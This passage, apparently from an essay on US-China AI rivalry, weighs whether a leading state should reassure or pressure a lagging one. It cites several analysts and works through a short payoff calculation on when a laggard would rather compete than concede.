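Reassurance could also look like weakness. If a laggard thinks a leader that promises restraint cares less about winning, it may see a better chance for itself and try harder. It might also threaten war to extract further promises. Patell and Guest acknowledge that rivals could demand unreasonable commitments, and suggest focusing on methods of commitment that suit reasonable promises, such as a promise to respect sovereignty. They argue that the purpose of restraint is to spare the United States a war, not to do an adversary a favour. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning. A leader can also promise restraint without slowing down, and Mazarr wants the United States to keep investing in AI so that it doesn't fall decisively behind.

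Some leaders may prefer a frightened rival, hoping that fear will produce concessions. Scott Bessent has claimed that China agreed to talk about AI because the United States was ahead, which suggests that he sees some value in pressure. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, the political scientist Karl Mueller treats threats and reassurance as ways to prevent an attack on an AI programme, along with making the programme hard to damage.

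Pressure, however harsh, works only if the laggard expects to be safer after conceding. In the earlier example of a laggard deciding whether to settle, competing was worth −6 and conceding −2, so it conceded. Now suppose it fears that the leader will dominate it even if it concedes, which would make conceding worth −10 instead of −2. If it thinks the chance of this is above 50 per cent, conceding is worth less than −6 on average, and it does better to compete.

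A leader that wants concessions has to say what the laggard would get for stopping, and the laggard has to believe it. American officials' talk of catastrophe may frighten Chinese leaders, but it gives them no reason to think China would be safe if it dropped out of the race.
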